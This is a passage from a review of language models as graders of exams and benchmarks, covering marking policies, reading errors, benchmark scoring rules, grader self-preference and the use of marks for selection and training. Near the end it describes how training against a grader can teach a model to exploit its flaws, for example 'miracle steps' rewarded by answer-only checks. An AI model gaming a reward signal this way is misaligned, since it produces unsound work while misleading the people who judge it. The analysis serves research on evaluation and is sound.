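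Tang and colleagues then added one marked example to the prompt, a response that had earned full marks. The correlation on mid-level scripts fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. With this example, GPT-4o's average mark ranged from 3 to 6 for a script that the instructors had given 14.5, and from 12.5 to 15.75 for one that they had given 6.75. A perfect answer doesn't show how to award partial credit, so a half-finished script would have been a more useful example.

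Markers can settle a disagreement by discussion if one of them overlooked something. But if the scheme leaves a decision open, the examiner has to make that decision before anyone can call the model's mark right or wrong. Researchers could ask markers to explain their differences after marking independently, then report which kind of disagreement they found.

### Strict and lenient marking

Some of these decisions concern the whole exam, such as how much to forgive poor notation or missing justification. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* tested two policies on 28 submissions to an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. The exam had seven questions, with an instructor's scheme and one set of human marks. The baseline policy demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, while the liberal one gave credit for valid ideas even if the presentation was imperfect.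 Six configurations of 2026 models marked under both. The table gives the MAE in each student's total:

| Grader | Baseline policy | Liberal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.5 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 13.8 |

The liberal policy reduced the error for all six, but the errors remained large. The students' totals under human marking spanned only about 30 marks, and even the best grader was off by more than a quarter of that range. On individual questions, the best configurations gave the same mark as human marking 22% of the time.

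Under the baseline policy, some graders' errors ran almost entirely in one direction. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking was off by an average of 2.29 marks per question. Over seven questions, errors of that size would add up to about 16 marks if they never cancelled, and its average error in the total was 15.96. The researchers added the liberal policy because they had noticed in preliminary marking that the baseline was too harsh. Its success on the same exam was therefore likely, and another exam might need the opposite correction. On ProofBench, for example, most graders were too generous, and stricter instructions helped them.

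Lenient marking doesn't necessarily rank students better. Under the liberal policy, the correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, though with 28 students this could be chance. Its MAE on the last question rose from 2.61 to 2.93. A teacher choosing between policies should check both the average mark and the ranking on a few scripts marked by hand.

The team may also have introduced errors by using commercial chat interfaces and trying to have many submissions marked in one session. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced unusable output until the researchers split the scripts into three batches, and even then its totals hardly correlated with the human totals (0.01 under the baseline policy and 0.20 under the liberal policy). Chen and Wan sent each answer in a separate call, which prevents the model from confusing one student's work with another's. The discrete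 mathematics trial also had no second human marker, so there is no way to tell how much of the error comes from the human marks.

### A handwritten exam marked by Claude

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) to mark a handwritten computer graphics exam. The model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can open files and divide a job among several copies of the model. It took about 45 minutes to mark the scripts of 60 students, who wrote in a mixture of Arabic and English. AlGhamdi taught the course, wrote the exam and the marking scheme, and was the only human marker.

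On 20 of the scripts, Claude's totals correlated at 0.97 with AlGhamdi's. The mean absolute error was 0.85 marks out of 20, and the bias was +0.68. But AlGhamdi calculated these figures after comparing the two sets of marks, raising eight human marks to match Claude's and overruling seven of Claude's. Such changes can correct real mistakes, but they also make the disagreement look smaller.

Another 15 scripts had human marks that AlGhamdi didn't revise. On these, Claude's MAE was 1.45 and its bias was +1.18. These scripts came from other students, so the revisions may not explain the whole difference. An MAE of 1.45 is still the safer estimate for an instructor who wants to know what to expect from the first set of marks.

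Claude marked these 15 scripts again a week later. Its two totals for a script differed by 0.78 marks on average, but the second run inflated marks even more, with a bias of +1.37. Comparing the two runs would have reassured an instructor that the marking was consistent, but would not have shown that the marks were too high.

Agreement also varied by type of question, which the totals don't show. Claude gave the same mark as AlGhamdi on 99% of multiple-choice answers, but on only 55% to 65% of the written, analytical, evaluative and drawing answers. Multiple-choice questions carried a quarter of the exam's marks, so agreement would probably be lower on an exam with only written solutions.

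### Schemes adapted from past marking

For *EduMARS*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 4,501 handwritten answers from two mock versions of China's university entrance exam, covering eight school subjects. Ten experienced teachers wrote the marking schemes, trying to anticipate alternative methods and common misconceptions. They then gave each relevant step in an answer a mark and a reason. To provide a human baseline, five other teachers independently marked answers using the same question, reference answer and image that the models received.

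In the study's main method, a language model writes a new marking scheme for each question. The model lists the key points of the reference solution and uses them to search a database of marking rules and past student errors. It keeps the ten most relevant rules and turns them into scoring points that define correct, partly correct and incorrect work. The model doesn't use the student's answer until the scheme is finished.

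The table gives results for two 2025 models. The average error is a share of the marks available. The step score is an F1 score that counts a step only if the grader finds the same step as the teachers, gives a similar reason and awards the same mark:

| Grader and method | Average error | Rank correlation | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.092 | 0.945 | 0.923 |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 0.191 | 0.638 | 0.338 |
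| GPT-5, three marked examples | 0.178 | 0.665 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5, adapted scheme | 0.082 | 0.825 | 0.584 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plain prompt | 0.204 | 0.645 | 0.356 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, adapted scheme | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.612 |

With adapted schemes, both models had a smaller average error than the teachers, but they ranked the answers less accurately and gave the exact mark much less often. The teachers must have made fewer but larger errors. The comparison is rough because the models marked only 1,200 of the answers.

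The low step scores matter to any teacher who wants to show students where they lost marks. A total can be right even if the grader credits the wrong steps, because the errors can cancel. Some of the gap may come from the scoring method, which in mathematics and science requires an exact match with the text of the teachers' step. A grader that quotes a neighbouring line gets no credit.

Zhao and colleagues don't explain where the database's rules and errors came from. If some came from marking these same questions, the results would overstate how well the method works on a new exam. They also tested whether the model needs to write a scheme or can mark directly from the rules it finds. But all six results for the version without a scheme are identical to those of a different method elsewhere in the paper. One of the two sets is probably a copying error, so we can't tell from this test whether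 the scheme is needed.

The model-written schemes look sensible. For a 14-mark problem about two objects on a turntable, Gemini and a teacher both gave the three parts 3, 5 and 6 marks. They differed only in how they divided the marks within a part. For instance, the teacher gave three marks for the equations of both objects together, while Gemini gave two marks for one equation and one for the other.

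### Reading errors and marking errors

A handwritten exam can lose marks because the grader misreads or misjudges it. In 2024, Kortemeyer and colleagues considered reading the handwriting the greatest challenge. They used MathPix, a program that converts images of formulas into text, and passed whatever it couldn't read to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. MathPix often left crossed-out calculations as images, which GPT-4V sometimes transcribed as if the student had meant to keep them.

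Letting GPT-4V read whole pages by itself was worse. In one script it read a temperature of 293.12 K as 33.72 K. The grader's instructions were not to deduct points for likely transcription errors, but a grader that sees only the text can't reliably distinguish a misread digit from a student's slip, so it may also leave real mistakes unpenalized.

Newer models read the image directly, without a separate transcription step, but they still make reading errors. In AlGhamdi's exam, a student circled the right option, crossed it out and circled a wrong one. Claude read the crossed-out circle as the answer and gave the mark, although it had handled the same kind of correction properly elsewhere in the script. In a drawing question, a student joined two points that should have stayed separate and wrote "not stripes" beside the drawing. Claude relied on the note and gave full marks.

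Claude made marking errors even when the handwriting was clear. In one question, students had to explain what grey values in a material map mean for how a surface looks. Claude gave credit to answers that contained words such as "smooth" and "rough" but didn't explain the connection. In another, students had to respond to a friend's misleading advice about frame rates, and Claude tended to give marks to answers that only defined the technical terms. QWK was only 0.26 and 0.15 on the two parts of that question.

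Zhao and colleagues tried to measure how much reading the handwriting affects marking by giving the models a machine transcription in addition to the image. GPT-5's average error fell only from 0.191 to 0.185, and they conclude that judgement is the main bottleneck. Their error analysis supports this, since the models often found the right step and gave a valid reason but awarded the wrong number of marks. However, the transcription may have contained mistakes. A stronger test would have the same grader mark the handwritten answers and versions typed by people, so that any difference in marks would come from reading.

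Reading errors can also affect follow-through credit, though these trials give little direct evidence about such credit. If a grader that recomputes the student's results misreads an early number, the later results will no longer seem to follow from it, and the grader may withhold several marks for a mistake the student never made.

A marking scheme can easily omit a policy on follow-through, as the thermodynamics scheme does. Many of its scoring points specify a numerical result, such as an outlet enthalpy of 419.04 kJ/kg, and allow fewer points for minor errors, but they don't specify how to mark a wrong value that comes from an earlier step. GPT-4 tends to judge a solution as a whole, which would also make follow-through credit hard to apply, because the grader has to reject one step and still accept the next. Researchers could test this by comparing human and model marks only on the steps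 after a student's first error.

### Sending doubtful scripts to a person

A teacher can save time by checking only the marks that are most likely to be wrong. The usual way to find them is to run the grader several times and see how much the results vary. Kortemeyer and colleagues measured this variation with the standard deviation of ten marks, so they would trust a score of 14 ± 2 more than one of 14 ± 5.

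Chen and Wan's verdicts are sets of yes-or-no answers, so they used entropy, a measure of how evenly the runs divide among different outcomes. If a share $p_i$ of the five runs gives outcome $i$, the normalised entropy is

$$H=-\frac{\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i}{\log_2 5}.$$

The measure of disagreement is 0 when all five runs agree and 1 when all five differ. It is 0.31 when one run differs from the other four, and 0.42 when the runs split three to two. With Chen and Wan's threshold of 0.4, an answer therefore goes to a person when at least two runs differ from the most common outcome.

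For the first question, this rule selected 17 of the 96 answers, including 6 of the 13 on which GPT-4o's final verdict differed from both humans. A random selection of 17 would include two or three of those 13. Reviewing every answer with any disagreement between runs would catch 9 of the 13 but require checking 26 answers. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in all five runs on the other four.

This check misses consistent errors, such as the generous marks Claude gave in AlGhamdi's trial, so a teacher also needs to mark a random sample of scripts by hand, including some on which the runs agree.

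Another approach is to review the scripts where a marking error is most likely to change the grade. AlGhamdi's rules flagged any total within two marks of a grade boundary, and 46 of the 60 scripts had at least one flag. AlGhamdi attributes this to the way the students' scores clustered, but the rule itself is broad. With boundaries at 10, 14 and 17, it covers every total from 8 to 19 out of 20. A narrower margin would leave fewer scripts to review, but because the average error was 1.45 marks, it would also miss some wrong grades.

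The decision to pass or fail a student can be treated separately from the exact mark. According to AlGhamdi's review of earlier work, about 95% of the thermodynamics scripts that GPT-4 passed deserved to pass, but GPT-4 passed only about half of the scripts that deserved it. For every 100 students who deserved to pass, it would pass about 50, along with two or three who should have failed. A person would have to mark all the remaining scripts, because the other 50 would be mixed in with most of the failing ones.

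Better models can still leave people with a lot to mark. The same review describes a later calculus exam at ETH Zurich, where GPT-5 (2025) marked the work of 342 students. A filter used the pattern of marks to estimate which results were safe to accept. With cautious settings, it raised R² (the share of variation in the human marks that the model's marks account for) from 0.85 to 0.95, but it left about 70% of the items for people to mark.

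## Scoring points in published AI benchmarks

An exam mark has to be right for each student, whereas a benchmark ranks AI systems by their average score over many solutions. Random marking errors largely cancel in the average, but errors that favour one system or recur on every weak solution do not. Benchmark designers also have to choose how to turn scoring points into a score, and that choice can affect the result more than the grader's mistakes do.

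### Physics olympiads with official schemes

*HiPhO* tests 30 models on 13 physics olympiad papers from 2024 and 2025, seven of which have official marking schemes. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), applies these schemes one scoring point at a time. Each call contains the question, the solution and a single point, and the grader may return only a number. Using separate calls makes it harder for the grader to mark on overall impression instead of following the scheme, but the number-only output gives no explanation to anyone checking a mark.

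Each problem gets two scores. The answer score gives credit only for correct final answers. The step score adds up the scoring points, and if there are several official solutions, it is the highest total under any of them. The benchmark then keeps the larger score:

$$\text{problem score}=\max(\text{answer score},\ \text{step score}).$$

On the six papers without a scheme, only final answers can earn marks. On the other seven, a correct final answer earns full marks however the model reached it. The rule therefore corrects step scores that are too low when the answer is right, but it never lowers step scores that are too high.

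The check against human marking covers one attempt each by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 at the 2024 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO):

| Part | Gemini 2.5 Pro: expert | Answer score | Step score | Claude Sonnet 4: expert | Answer score | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1B | 4.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 2A | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
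| 2B | 4.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 3A | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 3B | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Total | 24.8 | 18.8 | 24.6 | 18.7 | 12.3 | 18.3 |

The step totals are only 0.2 and 0.4 marks below the expert's, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. The absolute errors on the six parts add up to 3.8 marks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.4 for Claude. Keeping the larger score raises Gemini's part 2A from 4.7 to the correct 5.2, but on part 1B it keeps 6.0, although the expert and the answer check both gave 4.4.

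The paper doesn't report totals under the combined rule. Applying the rule to these parts gives totals of 25.1 and 18.3. The benchmark applies it to smaller units, which can raise the totals but not lower them. Two scripts from one exam are limited evidence, and neither comes from a weak model. Graders tend to mark weak models' work most generously.

The choice of grader can also change which medal a model wins. When GPT-4o (2024) applied the same scheme, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's script 18.9 marks, below the benchmark's gold cutoff of 20.8 for that exam. The script would therefore win silver under GPT-4o and gold under the expert. Marking only the final answers would also have produced a silver.

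The cutoffs are lenient too. IPhO medals depend on both theory and experiment, but *HiPhO* sets its gold cutoff at the lowest theory mark of any gold medallist. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared that cutoff although 21 of the 37 human gold medallists scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode cleared it by half a mark when graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Steps from the model's own derivation

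PhysElite (Xu et al., August 2026) is a benchmark of 11,586 problems. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) grade the steps of each response's own derivation, so the problems don't need a marking scheme. The process score is the average of the three models' marks.

Its check against experts is much larger than *HiPhO*'s. Experts marked 800 responses, and a second expert independently marked 400 of them. The MAE of the graders' average, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 in both Chinese and English and ranged from 0.06 in mechanics to 0.13 in optics. The two experts agreed at a rate of 0.95, while pairs of graders agreed at rates of 0.81 to 0.87.

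One disagreement was over a problem in which two identical balls, at temperatures $T_0$ and $2T_0$, come into thermal contact. The response correctly calculated the entropy change as $mc\ln(9/8)$. GPT-5.2 gave one step 0.5 because the response didn't describe the reversible path behind the formula. The expert gave it 1 because the formula depends only on the initial and final temperatures. A marking scheme could have specified in advance how much explanation the step needed.

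The mean absolute error doesn't show whether the graders were too generous, and Xu and colleagues don't break it down by the model that wrote the response. This matters because Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the graders and Grok 4.2 isn't, and each leads on one of the two scores. Grok leads on final answers, with 33.7% to Claude's 28.1%, while Claude leads on process scores, with 49.6 to Grok's 47.6.

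Favouritism alone could explain the 2-point lead only if Claude overrated its own responses by 6 points out of 100, since its marks make up a third of the average. Rough estimates from ProofBench put self-preference at 0.2 to 0.4 marks out of seven, equivalent to 3 to 6 points out of 100. Claude may also have got further than Grok in the problems it failed, or written out more of the easy steps. A simple test for favouritism would be to leave out each grader's marks for its own responses.

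Other models' changes in rank are harder to attribute to favouritism. Kimi K2 Thinking falls from joint sixth on answers to tenth on process. DeepSeek-V3 is among the models that overtake it, and neither model's developer has a model among the graders.

### Counting the steps covered

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, return to a fixed list of steps. Their benchmark, ReasoningMath-Plus, has 150 problems, each with a list of 2 to 10 intermediate results that a correct solution needs. Human annotators scored solutions out of 10 with this formula:

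$$\text{score}=\max\left(0,\ 7\cdot\frac{M}{N}+A-P_{\text{redundancy}}-P_{\text{first error}}-P_{\text{rigour}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of standard steps, $M$ is the number that the solution covers correctly, and $A$ is 3 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each penalty is at most 1. If the first critical error is at step $k$, its penalty is $1-(k-1)/N$, so an earlier error gets a larger penalty.

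Suppose a solution covers four of five steps, has its first critical error at step 2 and still reaches the right answer. It gets 5.6 marks for steps and 3 for the answer, then loses 0.8 for the error, which leaves 7.8. The formula gives every step the same weight, however routine.

The benchmark's automatic score uses a different formula. Gemini 3 Pro (2025) judges each step of the response as valid or invalid, using the standard steps as a reference. The starting score is the share of valid steps multiplied by 10. A program then deducts up to 3 marks if the number of steps differs from the reference and up to 5 for the first error, with the deduction again largest when that error comes earliest.

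Of 996 solutions with a correct final answer, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less on this automatic scale. Zheng and colleagues call these "lucky guesses". Some probably are, but the formula can also give a low score to mostly sound work. For example, if the reference has five steps and a solution has ten, the grader might reject only the solution's first step. The solution would start with a score of 9, lose 3 marks for its length and 5 for the early error, and end with 1.

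The length penalty is severe even for a solution with no errors. If a solution is longer than the reference, the penalty is $4re^{r}$, capped at 3 marks, where $r$ is the relative difference in length. A flawless eight-step solution to a problem with a five-step reference loses the full 3 marks and scores 7.

Together, the two penalties lowered the models' scores by about 2.7 to 3.2 marks. The top three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao Seed 1.6 and Qwen3-Max, scored 4.89, 4.78 and 4.69. With gaps this small, a modest change to the length penalty might reorder them. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) goes further and deducts up to half of a solution's score for wordiness, the same maximum as for leaving parts of the question unanswered.

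Giving the grader the standard steps also seems to have made it less accurate. Gemini 3 Pro's QWK with the human scores was 0.44 when it had the steps and 0.61 when it had only the final answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the grader was more likely to accept other valid routes without the steps. The result is a little surprising, because the formula for the human scores counts coverage of the standard steps. The two versions also used different prompts, so the steps may not fully explain the difference.

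### A scale of 0, 1, 6 and 7

*HiPhO* and PhysElite are designed to measure partial progress finely, while *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, from Google DeepMind, grades it more simply. The guidelines for IMO-ProofBench, its set of olympiad proof problems, define four marks: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for the rest. The human experts could still give any whole mark from 0 to 7.

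IMO-GradingBench tests graders rather than solvers. It collects 1,000 model-written solutions to the harder problems, with the experts' marks converted to the four categories. The categories contain roughly equal numbers of solutions, so a grader can't do well by giving everything a zero.

ProofAutoGrader, the benchmark's automatic grader, runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and receives the problem, the reference solution, the guidelines and the candidate solution. The prompt, which Ospanov and colleagues reproduce, doesn't allow 6 marks for a solution that leaves a major component unproved. It generally reserves a score of 1 for progress that the guidelines list, so a good start on a different route is likely to get no marks. Abandoned attempts don't count against a solution that ends with a complete proof.

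Using four categories leaves the grader with fewer decisions, but a grader that mistakes a major gap for a minor one gives the solution 6 marks instead of 1. The scale also has no mark between 1 and 6 for a half-finished proof, which can change how models rank. Suppose that on a finer scale one model earns 3 marks on each of six problems, for a total of 18, while another solves two problems completely and earns nothing on the rest, for a total of 14. If each 3 becomes a 1, the first model's total drops to 6 and it ranks below the second.

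The team kept human marks for its main results because it didn't consider automatic graders a full substitute for experts, even though ProofAutoGrader's average marks correlated closely with the experts'.

A pass or fail grade is enough for some purposes. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three inexpensive open models a reference proof and a human-written grading scheme and asked them to pass or fail each solution. On 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, two of them, GPT-OSS-120B (2025) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026), agreed with the human verdicts statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), at a quarter to a hundredth of the cost. A sample of 200 could be too small to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

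Across all 1,000 solutions, when all three graders had to pass a proof for it to be accepted, humans had also passed up to 85.5% of the accepted proofs. A majority vote accepted up to 91.2% of the proofs that humans had passed, but it also accepted more bad ones. Both figures would change on a set with a different mix of good and bad proofs.

### How MathArena marks proofs

MathArena, whose marked solutions served as test data for RefGrader, has relied heavily on human markers. According to *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), four former olympiad contestants marked mostly anonymised solutions to the 2025 USAMO after a trial run on three older problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official juries of two undergraduate competitions, the Putnam and the Miklós Schweitzer, later marked models' solutions. The Schweitzer jury didn't know that a model had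 written the solutions it marked.

For the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) wrote the marking schemes from several reference solutions, using ProofBench's method. Several schemes weren't good enough, and some excluded even minor variations of a valid approach. The team significantly changed most of them by hand.

Even so, the team later concluded that it had underestimated how much the schemes mattered. Small wording problems often misled the graders and caused much of their disagreement with the human markers. This finding qualifies the favourable ratings that ProofBench's schemes received.

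Gemini then rewrote every solution in a standard format, so that presentation would affect the marks less. Three 2026 models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the rewritten solutions and could run code to check calculations. If their marks were within two points of each other, the pipeline kept the lowest. Otherwise each grader saw all three assessments and marked the solution again, and the pipeline kept the lowest revised mark. The team recommends a limit of one point, but a bug set it at two during this exam.

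Taking the lowest mark makes sense when graders are too generous, but it is too harsh when they are unbiased. With three unbiased graders whose errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest mark is about 0.85σ too low on average. It is worth checking that newer graders still mark too generously before reusing the rule.

Finally, people reviewed every solution alongside the graders' explanations, except on the two geometry problems, where many solutions consisted of pages of algebra. On those problems, they assumed that the graders had found all the errors and mainly checked that similar errors received the same deduction. An error there that all three graders missed would therefore have gone uncorrected.

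### When generosity changes the ranking

The same exam shows what a generous grader does to a league table. These are the percentages of the available marks that three models earned, first after human review and then under each way of grading:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Human review | Lowest of three | GPT-5.4 as grader | Claude Opus 4.6 as grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
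| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |

GPT-5.4 alone came as close to the human totals as the three graders together did. But the reviewers had read the graders' explanations, so the human marks aren't fully independent. Gemini and Claude both gave too many points, and the excess grew as the solutions got weaker. Gemini gave Claude's solutions 19 points too many and its own solutions 11 too many, so favouritism towards its own work doesn't explain the pattern.

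A simple model shows why the order survived. Let $L$ be the percentage of marks that a system deserves to lose, and let $c$ be the share of those marks that the grader wrongly gives back. The reported score is then

$$100-(1-c)L.$$

If $c$ is the same for every system, the gaps between their scores are multiplied by $1-c$ and the ranking stays the same. As the grader, Claude wrongly awarded 23% of the marks that Gemini should have lost and 22% of those that Claude itself should have lost. Gemini's lead over Claude fell from 27 points to 22.

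The order of two systems can change when $c$ differs between them. As a grader, Gemini gave back 44% of its own lost marks and 36% of Claude's. Suppose two systems were closer, with correct scores of 60% and 55%. If the grader gave back 36% of the first system's lost marks and 44% of the second's, their reported scores would be 74.4% and 74.8%, and the weaker system would rank higher.

This can happen without any favouritism. A grader might mark accurately except that it never gives less than 3 out of 7, much like the single-prompt grader in RefGrader's test. Suppose one system deserves 4 on every problem, while another deserves 7 on half the problems and 0 on the rest, for an average of 3.5. The grader leaves the first system's average at 4 but raises the second's to 5, because only the second has scores below 3.

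Style can have a similar effect even when marking is easy. MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark asks models to prove false statements, and the grader only has to classify what the model did. In the current version, claiming a proof earns 0 points, silently changing the statement earns 1, admitting failure or openly changing the statement earns 2, and recognising that the statement is false earns 3. The score is capped at 1 if the changed statement still contradicts the known result.

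The team had three other 2026 models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, regrade the September responses of 11 systems. The three models agreed with the original grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on at least 96.9% of responses. Ten systems' scores changed by at most 2.3 percentage points, but Muse Spark Open's score rose by 5.0 to 7.5 points because some of its answers were ambiguous or incomplete.

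Smaller gaps between scores also make chance more likely to affect the ranking. An olympiad has only six problems, and the MathArena team considers its proof competitions suitable for tracking general progress but not for reliably comparing models. Reporting the grader's bias separately for each system and for weak, middling and strong solutions can make a benchmark's ranking more trustworthy. If a human-marked sample shows that the grader makes similar errors across systems whose marks have a similar spread, a generous grader will mostly raise the scores rather than change the ranking.

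### What formal proof checking settles

MathArena has since retired its competition benchmarks. The best model released before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on that exam, while GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 exam. MathArena's current benchmarks avoid expert marking of proofs. One of them, ArXivLean, takes results from recent research papers and requires models to prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

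If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions. A persuasive style or an unfamiliar method doesn't affect the grade. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original claim. At MathArena, a team member with Lean experience does this, and a program prevents models from altering the statement in their submissions.

Formal checking can't determine how much credit partial progress deserves. In ArXivLean, a submission that proves nine of ten necessary lemmas fails, with no partial credit. A benchmark could award marks for each lemma, and Lean would check the proofs reliably, but somebody would still have to choose the lemmas and their marks. For the 2025 USAMO problem about polynomials, Lean could confirm a proof of the lemma on consecutive zero coefficients, but it couldn't determine that the lemma deserves two marks out of seven,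 or how many marks to give a solution that doesn't need it.

The lack of partial credit matters most when few models succeed. The MathArena team keeps only statements whose proofs can reasonably be written in Lean, because models score near zero without that selection. Scores on an unselected set would therefore show little about which models had come close.

Writing proofs in Lean also requires coding skill. GPT-6.1 Sol ranks first on MathArena's other two current benchmarks, but on the 53 Lean problems from September it scored 35.8%, against 47.2% for Opus 5.5. MathArena's team suggests that Opus may benefit from stronger coding. The difference is only six problems, but it shows that a ranking can reflect more than mathematical ability even when the grader's errors are removed.

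Before Lean can check a proof written in ordinary language, someone has to translate it. If the translation fails, the fault may lie with the candidate or the translator. If it succeeds, the translator may have filled a gap for which the candidate should have lost marks.

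## Using the marks to select and train models

AI developers also use marks to choose between solutions and to train models. In *best-of-n selection*, a model writes n solutions to a problem and a program keeps the one with the highest mark. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many solutions, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to make solutions like the highly marked ones more likely. Both methods favor the solutions that the grader marks highest, including the ones it marks too highly, whereas an agreement study tests the grader on solutions that nobody picked for their marks.

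A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the marks the solutions deserve have standard deviation τ, that the grader's errors are independent with standard deviation σ, and that both are normally distributed. Let $e_n$ be the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Then, on average,

$$\text{real gain}=\frac{e_n\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}},\qquad \text{excess mark}=\frac{e_n\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

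The real gain is how much better the chosen solution is than an average one, and the excess mark is how much the grader overrates it. For 16 solutions, $e_n$ is about 1.77. If τ is 2 marks and σ is 1, the real gain is 3.2 marks and the excess is 0.8, although the grader is unbiased over all 16 solutions. If the problem is hard and all the solutions are similarly weak, τ might be 0.5. The real gain then falls to 0.4 marks and the excess rises to 1.6.

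Grading errors matter even more in training, because training changes which solutions get graded. An error that affects one solution in a hundred barely changes the results of an agreement study. But a model in training writes many thousands of solutions, and if some of them earn marks because of that error, the algorithm trains the model to write more like them.

### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

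*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tested selection on 29 problems from 2025. OpenAI's o3 (2025) wrote 16 proofs of each, and three experts divided up the marking of all 464. ProofGrader, which takes the median of five o3 marks, then chose one proof per problem. The table gives the average expert mark of the chosen proofs:

| Method of choosing | Average expert mark out of 7 |
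|---|---|
| o3 judging each proof correct or incorrect | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Best possible choice | 4.62 |

The study reports that ProofGrader closes 78% of the gap between the other two, which is correct, since (4.14 − 2.48)/(4.62 − 2.48) = 77.6%. The remaining gap of 0.48 marks per problem adds up to about 14 marks over the 29 problems. ProofGrader could lose that many by choosing a worthless proof over a perfect one twice. With so few problems, the percentage is only approximate.

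The ceiling of 4.62 is also slightly too high. The same expert marks determine which proof is best and what it scores, so overly generous marks raise the average. This makes ProofGrader look a little worse than it is. But the experts and ProofGrader both worked from marking schemes, presumably the same ones, which makes ProofGrader look better.

A correct-or-incorrect grader chooses badly because it can't rank the proofs within either group. If it accepts five of the 16, it can't distinguish a proof that deserves 5 marks from one that deserves 7, and if it rejects all 16, it can't identify the one with the most progress. Among the graders that used the full scale, ProofGrader did best, followed by a single run with the same materials, a run with only the reference solution and a run with none of these materials. This was also the order in the agreement tests.

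The study also had o3 compare proofs in pairs. For 16 proofs, a full tournament compares every pair and takes 120 comparisons, while a knockout takes 15. Both chose proofs that were better than average but worse than those ProofGrader chose, and some of the pairwise methods got worse as the number of candidates grew. ProofGrader marks each proof five times, for a total of 80 calls, so the study's description of pairwise comparison as needing much more computation applies to the tournament but not to a single knockout.

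This experiment is good evidence for using ProofGrader to choose among proofs, because experts marked every candidate. It is weaker evidence for using ProofGrader in training, because o3 had never trained against it. ProofGrader tends to give too many marks to proofs that mirror the marking scheme, and this could do more damage if a model learned to write such proofs.

### From marks to training

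A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution i receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm compares that reward with the group's average μ and standard deviation s:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}.$$

The algorithm makes a solution more likely if its *advantage* $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Giving every solution one mark too many doesn't affect training, because the extra mark cancels out of the advantage.

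The usual reward for mathematics is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If every solution in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group about two-thirds of the time, but partial credit can still give those attempts different rewards.

Answer-only rewards also reinforce bad arguments that happen to reach the correct answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such solutions from a small model trained with these rewards in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. In one problem, the model must find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tries two pairs that fail, then produces the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checks this pair only at n = 1 and declares it the only solution,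 yet an answer-only reward gives the argument full credit.

Mang and colleagues call an unexplained jump to a correct result a *miracle step*. It is one of six kinds of flaw they found in solutions with correct answers. Others include dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero and assuming that a triangle is equilateral.

To investigate the cause, they had the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had used miracle steps and 63% of those where its solution had other flaws. They suspect the model had memorised many of the answers, but they describe the link as a correlation.

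### Three rewards built from scoring points

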